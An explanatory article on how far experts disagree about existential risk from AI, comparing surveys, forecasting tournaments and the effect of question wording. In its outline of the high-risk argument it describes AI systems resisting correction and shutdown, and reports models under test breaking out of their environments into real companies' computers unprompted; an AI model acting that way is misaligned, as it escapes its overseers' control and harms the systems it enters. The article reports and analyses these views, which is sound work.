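# Expert disagreement about existential risk from AI, and how experts should weigh their own possible error

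## What do experts disagree about, and what would humility require of them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Estimates of its likelihood from machine learning researchers, philosophers and forecasters range from almost zero to near certainty. Some of the people building the technology are among the concerned, who put the risk high, and others are among the skeptics, who put it low, though not always at zero. Estimates this far apart cannot all be good readings of the same evidence, so some experts must be badly wrong, and each expert has to decide how much weight to give the possibility of being one of them.

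The argument reached the general public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, and he accused both on the social platform X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning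 that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought the risk from existing models was low, as *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (PinkNews, 2026) noted, but he worried about how fast they were improving.

Other experts took sides within days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of it was marketing, since both companies were preparing for public share sales. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested.

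Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both of them are now deeply worried, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He had earlier put the chance below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, put it at 99.999999%; TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives both figures. The dispute goes back to at least 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

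### What the numbers measure

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers, such as a future in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost any say in what happens to them. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often quote these figures without giving a date or saying which outcomes they count.

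Small changes of wording matter. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan quoted the sentence without the parenthesis, which turns a claim about existential catastrophe into one about extinction alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify how many people would die.

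An invented example shows how much an estimate of AI risk can depend on the question asked. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 40% chance that people soon lose control of it permanently, and if they do, a 50% chance that everyone dies shortly after. The example ignores every other route to disaster.

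| What someone asks her | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction by 2036? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2036? | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| Will it do so, if superintelligence arrives? | 40% |

She could offer any of the four as her P(doom) without contradicting herself, and two people who agreed about everything could still argue over 10% and 40%. Hubinger's figure is clearer than most because it names an outcome (everyone dead) and a period (ten years) and attaches no condition. Yampolskiy was talking about the next century, and according to Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*, he expects humanity to end unless people manage to write highly complex software with no bugs. Part of the gap between Hubinger and Yampolskiy therefore comes from the difference between a decade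 and a century. LeCun and Yampolskiy, though, disagree about the world itself, so no choice of wording will reconcile their views.

### The two arguments in outline

The argument for high risk starts from AI companies' aim of building AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems can help design the next, and progress may become too fast for anyone to follow or stop. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. Engineers train AI systems rather than programming their aims directly, and they have no reliable way to check what aims the training produced. Marks says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Almost any long-range aim is easier to reach with more computing power, more money and no risk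 of shutdown, so a system with a slightly wrong aim would tend to resist correction. If it could out-plan and out-hack its makers, it would succeed. Concerned experts see an early sign in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the computers of real companies, though no one had told them to. Many of these experts see a second route to catastrophe, in which people use powerful AI to make biological or other weapons.

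Skeptics dispute different steps in this chain. Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts the runaway improvement. He grants that AI has made striking advances in mathematics, his own field, but holds that present systems improve at objectives people set for them and that nothing so far shows a self-sustaining acceleration. He compares the hope for one with seventy years of attempts to make a living cell from plain chemicals, which have produced many of a cell's parts but never a whole cell. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October that he expects AI to advance gradually across many fields, so that no all-powerful system can appear suddenly. He attributes the summer's break-outs to "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, which he thinks better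 engineering can fix. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence to come eventually but doubts the last step, because a hostile superintelligence would still have to kill every person on Earth, and he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would do that.

Extinction from AI may depend on several steps, any of which could fail, but this supports the skeptics less than one might think. Take three steps: superintelligence arrives, people lose control of it, and the loss ends in extinction. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, arrives at 12.5%, which is above the threshold Hubinger named. Someone who gives each step only a 10% chance arrives at 0.1%, still ten times LeCun's ceiling. Very high estimates are also hard to reach, because 90% confidence in every step yields only 73%,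 and reaching 99% takes more than 99.6% confidence in each. Either side can dispute the number of steps or point to other routes to extinction. But a figure very close to 0% requires near certainty that some particular step will fail, and one very close to 100% requires near certainty that every step will happen, which is more than a good objection or a plausible story can establish.

### Belief, confidence and action

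People who argue about P(doom) tend to run together what probability to hold, how firmly to hold it, and what to do.

Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence should change them. A coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses has a 50% chance of heads on the next one. A bent coin that nobody has ever tossed might also get 50%, because there is no reason to favor either side. Ten heads in a row should leave the first estimate where it was and raise the second a lot. People who give probabilities about AI seldom say which kind of estimate they mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something like an engineer's failure rate for an aircraft.

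Someone can be humble about a probability and still act decisively. A doctor who sees a patient with a fever and a stiff neck might put the chance of bacterial meningitis at 5% or at 30%, and would admit that she cannot say which. She still starts antibiotics before the test results arrive, because delay could kill the patient and an unnecessary dose will probably do little harm.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes himself as being in much the same position. He does not know how worried he ought to be, and says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view on his readers. He nevertheless agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible thinking about the problem. He estimates that if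 mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved (the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability) would be over eight million. Joining a panel, like taking a dose of antibiotics, demands little, while a worldwide halt to AI development would require far greater sacrifices. The same uncertainty might therefore justify joining the panel without settling whether a halt is justified.

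Higher probability estimates don't reliably go with more drastic action. Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for urgent research and precaution if there is even a 1% chance that the next decade brings a technology humanity might not survive. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats a 5% chance of universal death as far more than enough to justify closing the entire field immediately. Hubinger puts the figure above 10% and works at a company that builds the technology. These positions differ less over the odds than over what a given action would achieve. Marks says that companies keep building partly for commercial reasons and partly because they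 fear "less responsible" competitors. Someone who shares that fear can think the danger is grave and still see no use in leaving.

### What humility asks for

Epistemic humility means giving proper weight to the chance that one's own evidence, reasoning or judgement is faulty. Answering 50% because the subject is murky does not achieve this, since it is a bold claim that humanity is as likely to end as not. A very low estimate can be humble if strong evidence supports it. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century far below 1%, and they have counted the large asteroids and worked out their orbits. LeCun has judged the danger from AI to be smaller than the danger from asteroids, but no one has comparable evidence about AI.

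A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it hasn't happened and no one would be left to check if it did. Any evidence of an expert's calibration therefore has to come from their forecasts on other questions.

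The form of overconfidence that matters most here is overprecision, which means being more certain of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% leaves one chance in a hundred million that anything will prove him wrong, including a treaty, a technical discovery or an error in his own reasoning. LeCun puts the risk at less than one in ten thousand, and that has to cover every way he could be wrong. A moderate estimate can also be overprecise, if an expert who says 12% refuses to consider 3% or 30%.

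Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is, not about the question itself. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that the cabin has been short of oxygen, which muddles people's thinking without their noticing. She has learned nothing about the fuel, but she should redo the calculation. Disagreement from other well-informed people is also higher-order evidence, and so is having a motive to avoid the question. By his own account, Gowers's earlier calm about AI risk did not come from weighing the arguments. He admits that he used to avoid the subject for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring, and that people who had studied the question answered his old objections long ago.

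Experts who worry about extinction also have reason to question their own judgement. Forlini cites reports that staff at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling out of fear that their work could do serious harm, and LeCun speaks of "paranoia". This distress is weak evidence at best about whether the worry is justified, because fear can distort judgement and people in real danger are also afraid. But researchers who spend every day among frightened colleagues have reason to recheck the argument, and those who have never read the other side's best case have reason to read it. Gowers asks anyone who dismisses the risk with a first, obvious objection to find the standard reply and answer it. Marcus challenges anyone who gives a high probability of extinction to explain how a machine with the motive and the intelligence would actually kill everyone.

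## How widely do experts disagree about the risk?

LeCun and Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the range, but surveys give a better idea of where other experts fall. Since 2016, researchers have put some version of the question to thousands of AI scientists, as well as to forecasters and people who work on catastrophic risk. The answers differ a good deal between these groups and far more within them.

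### The newest forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel, known as LEAP, that answers a survey every month. Its members include experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. "Expert" has a broad meaning here, as the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

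In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates.

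| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Losing a tenth of humanity is not extinction. More than 800 million people would die, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War, but over seven billion would survive and might well recover. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody, however, would not count here. An expert's answer to this question could therefore be higher or lower than her P(doom).

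Two experts could also agree on every number in the table and still give risk estimates for 2100 that differ by a factor of five, because one expects slow AI progress and the other expects rapid progress. Someone who accepted both medians, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would estimate a 6% risk. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether any disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act.

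Superforecasters on the panel still see serious risks from AI. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a far smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public's figure was 35%.

Another expert panel looks much more alarmed at first sight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons development. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody takes new precautions. They put the chance above 5% for all 24 even with practical precautions. LEAP's experts gave between 0.08% and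 1% for the same year.

Much of this gap probably comes from the word "catastrophic". In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm as grave as the collapse of democratic norms. Covid-19 passed the first two thresholds. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher than MIT's. The Delphi figures are also means, which a minority of very high answers can pull well above the typical answer. So when the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years, that figure is not a P(doom).

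A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is even further from an estimate of existential risk. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed see a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Someone can believe that an accident would move governments while thinking one improbable. The experts' split over who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 is more relevant. Of those surveyed, 46% expect only a few actors to be able to, and 54% expect dozens of states and other groups, with hardly anyone in between. If the 54% are right, people who fear AI-assisted weapons have more reason to worry.

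### AI researchers and safety leaders

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views are older and come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has since 2016 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Other respondents saw slightly different wordings, one of which produced a median of 10%. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

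A fourth round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists its results as "coming soon". The latest available answers in the series are therefore from 2023, and AI has progressed a great deal since then.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the same 5% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. Yet between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave such AI a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. LEAP's experts think faster progress makes catastrophe several times more likely, so one might have expected the 5% to rise. Some researchers may have become more hopeful about safety in the meantime, since the mean estimate of that risk fell from 14% to 9%. Or many of them may have used 5% to mean something like "small, but too big to ignore", rather than calculating it.

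In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The researchers were also divided about speed, with 35% saying slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity and about 38% saying faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't establish how much opinion has changed, but they suggest that concern extends beyond a fringe of the field.

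People who work on the danger full time give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question covered every cause, not only AI. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, and the lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer among AI researchers in 2023.

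Hardly anyone devotes a career to preventing a disaster they consider almost impossible, so people at a meeting of AI safety leaders will give high estimates of the risk whether or not the danger is real. Researchers who looked into AI safety and left because they found the arguments weak would give low estimates for the same reason. This selection effect doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong. Some of them presumably took up the work because they had studied the arguments and found them strong, and they know the subject better than most people who answer surveys about it. But their median estimate isn't an independent check on those arguments, because people who reject the arguments rarely become safety leaders.

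Milder forms of the same effect appear when people choose to take part because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, in answer to almost the same question the AI Impacts respondents were asked. In an opt-in forecasting survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of participants gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, while 38% of the AI Impacts respondents put it at 10% or more.

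AI Impacts took more trouble than most to avoid a skewed sample. It invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 researchers. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. Even so, only 15% took part. If the other 85% would all have answered zero, the true median for the field would be zero, and the replies alone can't rule that out.

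Other evidence makes it unlikely that the estimates were high because alarmed researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare a sample of people who had replied with a sample who had not. Researchers in industry and highly cited authors had replied less often than others, but those who did reply gave estimates similar to their colleagues'. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little". These people are very unlikely to have replied out of alarm about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

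Many respondents had barely considered the question, which largely answers the objection that the survey's headline figure came from worried volunteers. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on that figure. Those who had thought about the question a lot gave a median of 9%. More thought may have improved their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more, and Grace and colleagues can't tell which.

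Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who study language and computing, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group answered, about 5%, so any argument from this result, in either direction, depends on assumptions about the views of those who didn't answer.

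### The 2022 tournament

Surveys usually record what people think before anyone has challenged them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before giving their last answers.

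The organizers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay the winner, so they offered money for explanations that persuaded other people. They also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, which gave everyone a reason to understand views they did not share.

Extinction and catastrophe were separate questions, as the study's lead author explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and the median AI expert 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The medians for human extinction from AI were lower:

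| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

People usually quote the gap in the last row, 0.38% against 3%, which is the smallest of the three. In 2022, superforecasters doubted that human-level AI would arrive by mid-century, which would help explain why they saw so little danger before then. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

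The 3% is also imprecise, because only about thirty AI experts took part. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median, so a different thirty experts from the same population could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. The interval for superforecasters is 0.10% to 0.75%, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. AI scientists who spend months in a tournament about the end of humanity are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues, so the median estimate among all AI scientists in 2022 might have been lower than 3%.

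Part of the disagreement is not specific to AI. According to the institute's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

### The spread inside each group

The institute also published the individual answers, which differ much more than the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple were far lower. Their estimates of the risk by 2030 varied by a factor of about 10 billion. The 15 specialists in existential risk agreed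 most closely, but even their estimates for 2100 varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

Ratios like 100 billion exaggerate the disagreement, because someone who means "practically impossible" may type one in a million or one in a trillion, and the difference would affect few decisions. But the spread isn't due to a few outliers. Even when the zeros and then the most extreme 5% of answers at each end are removed, estimates from superforecasters and experts together ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The AI experts disagree over larger probabilities, where the difference matters a great deal. Their median was 3%, but the group included both someone who believed one in a thousand and someone who believed nine in ten, who should want very different things from governments.

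The median estimate doesn't measure how widely experts disagree, because it depends only on the middle answer. Suppose five experts put the risk at one in a billion, one in a million, 3%, 30% and 90%. Their median is 3%. Five experts who answered 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4% would have the same median, even though they disagree far less.

The mean of the first group is just under 25%. The two high answers account for nearly all of it, and it would barely change if the skeptics moved from one in a million to one in a thousand. A geometric mean (multiply the five answers together and take the fifth root) gives the tiny answers far more influence and comes out at about 0.04%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. A fair summary of these five answers could therefore put the risk at 0.04%, 3% or 25%.

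This is why the researchers in the AI Impacts survey could have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. An answer can be at most 5 percentage points below the median but up to 95 points above it, and enough people gave high answers to pull the mean up. A skeptic who cites the 5% and a concerned expert who cites the 16% are both describing the data correctly, but the researchers disagree too much for either figure to represent a consensus. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has no idea which researcher to trust, because adopting the view of one picked at random would give them an average probability of 16.2%.

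The same caution applies to LEAP's 10%. It is the median of the experts' answers about a world of rapid progress, and a skeptic at 0.1% and a pessimist at 60% could both have contributed to it. An expert on either side who finds that her estimate is close to her field's median learns that it isn't unusual, but many colleagues with much the same training still think she is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

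People who refuse to give a number don't appear in any of these distributions. Refusal seems to be more common among skeptics, some of whom argue that the evidence is too thin to support any probability and that acting on one would be a mistake. No one seems to have surveyed skeptics as a group, as the summit's organizers surveyed safety leaders, so less is known about the low end of expert opinion than about the high end. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates, did give a number in 2021, putting the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, found this hard to believe, but the figure would not have put him among the most skeptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters.

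## How much do the numbers depend on how the question is asked?

Each of these estimates is an answer to a particular question in a particular format. For at least one group of people, changing the format changed the typical answer by a factor of more than half a million.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates the risk questions from its 2022 tournament. Answering in percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity goes extinct by 2100 from any cause, and 2% that AI causes its extinction by then. The AI estimate falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Ezra Karger, the study's lead author, told 80,000 Hours that his first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

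The researchers went back to the same people with a different form. It listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Each person then filled in the X in "1 in X" for the same risks as before.

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Fell by a factor of |
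|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

The second form contained no new information about AI, so at most one of the two answers was what these people believed, and perhaps neither was. Karger suspects that many people who choose a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. People mostly see percentages used for things like rain and elections, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may pick the smallest percentage that feels natural. People also differ on what counts as small. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction risk from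 AI and put the chance at around 15%.

The second form also biases answers, because a list of rare events suggests that the probability should be low. In a follow-up, the researchers cut the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", which is no more a considered probability than 2% was. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that 1 in 30 million is correct, or that it is the public's real opinion. The second form also changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more.

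### Would experts' answers move too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters, and no one appears to have published such a test since. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally in a discussion below its post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, guessed that the effect would be weaker in both groups. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. Grace and colleagues also think that quantitative training might protect AI researchers from the effect. They add that the researchers who have thought most about AI risk give higher numbers, which suggests to them that showing people more examples of risks wouldn't lower the estimates radically. This is only mildly reassuring, because thinking about AI doesn't give people practice with very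 small probabilities.

A weaker effect could still be large. If the second form cut the AI experts' median by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate.

AI researchers' answers to other questions change with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions sound nearly identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Part of this gap may have other explanations. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines. But forecasts for the task question also varied with the form of answer requested.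 Researchers asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed future years implied that it was 34 years away.

The extinction questions look steadier, with medians of 5%, 10% and 5% for three wordings. The researchers whose median was 10% estimated the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The others estimated the chance that AI advances would cause this in any way. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts argues that the headline result holds up across the different wordings, which is a good reason to doubt that a single odd phrase produced it. But none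 of the wordings asked for odds next to a list of rare events, so the similar results don't show whether AI researchers share the public's difficulty with small numbers.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object that surveys asking for predictions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something in response to the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

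Karanam, the team's main coder, describes reading and sorting these answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. She calls the result a corrective to media hype, but cautions that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The team put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about humans losing their power to act (1.0%) in separate categories. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the three groups together make up at most 8.4% of the answers. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have had engineered pandemics in mind, but Karanam notes that few gave specifics.

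This 3.4% and the 5% median from AI Impacts can both be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about disinformation, because she sees it every day. Another might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and name it anyway, because nothing else would be as bad. The UCL survey could have produced exactly the same answers if every respondent had believed in a 5% risk.

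The AI Impacts survey contains both patterns. When asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. Researchers in the same survey gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar. Grace and colleagues point out that high concern could mean that people think a scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both.

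The UCL answers are better evidence of what researchers think of when nobody has mentioned extinction. Most of them think of something else, which makes it hard to describe the field as preoccupied with the end of humanity. This also suggests that many of the researchers who give a 5% chance of extinction when asked are not firmly committed to that number. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term.

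The sample has weaknesses too. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. They offered no payment and assume that those who answered were not perfectly representative.

### When a vote share became a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report, in 2025, misdescribed what one of its questions measured. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

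An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues, who often disagree, to call it rapid. She would answer 23%, although she thinks rapid progress has no chance of happening. A second expert could think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for "rapid". Averaging over the two possibilities, he would also answer 23%, so readers couldn't tell from the answers that the two experts disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

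Asking people to predict a later vote lets the organizers reward accurate answers without having to rule on whether progress was "really" rapid. One of the report's authors at first defended calling the results probabilities, arguing that such questions draw on the wisdom of the crowd. But critics kept objecting in online discussions, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its public summary. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

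This mistake doesn't affect the panel's later estimates of catastrophe, because they give the risk if progress is slow and the risk if it is rapid. But combining them into one overall figure requires the probability of each kind of progress, and the 23% looked like one of those probabilities.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. The author who defended the probabilities, speaking unofficially, replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. Some panelists, however, thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree that much about the present could choose the same description and mean quite different things.

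### Do the numbers have any basis?

Some critics think the estimates are baseless however the question is asked. A week after Coxon's resignation, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk attacked the figure of more than 10% that Hubinger had given in support. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

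Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability deserves trust if it has one of three supports, and that estimates of extinction from AI have none of them. One support is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Shendruk gives the example of the chance of dying in a plane crash, which can be estimated from more than a century of aviation records. There is no such record of species building machines smarter than themselves.

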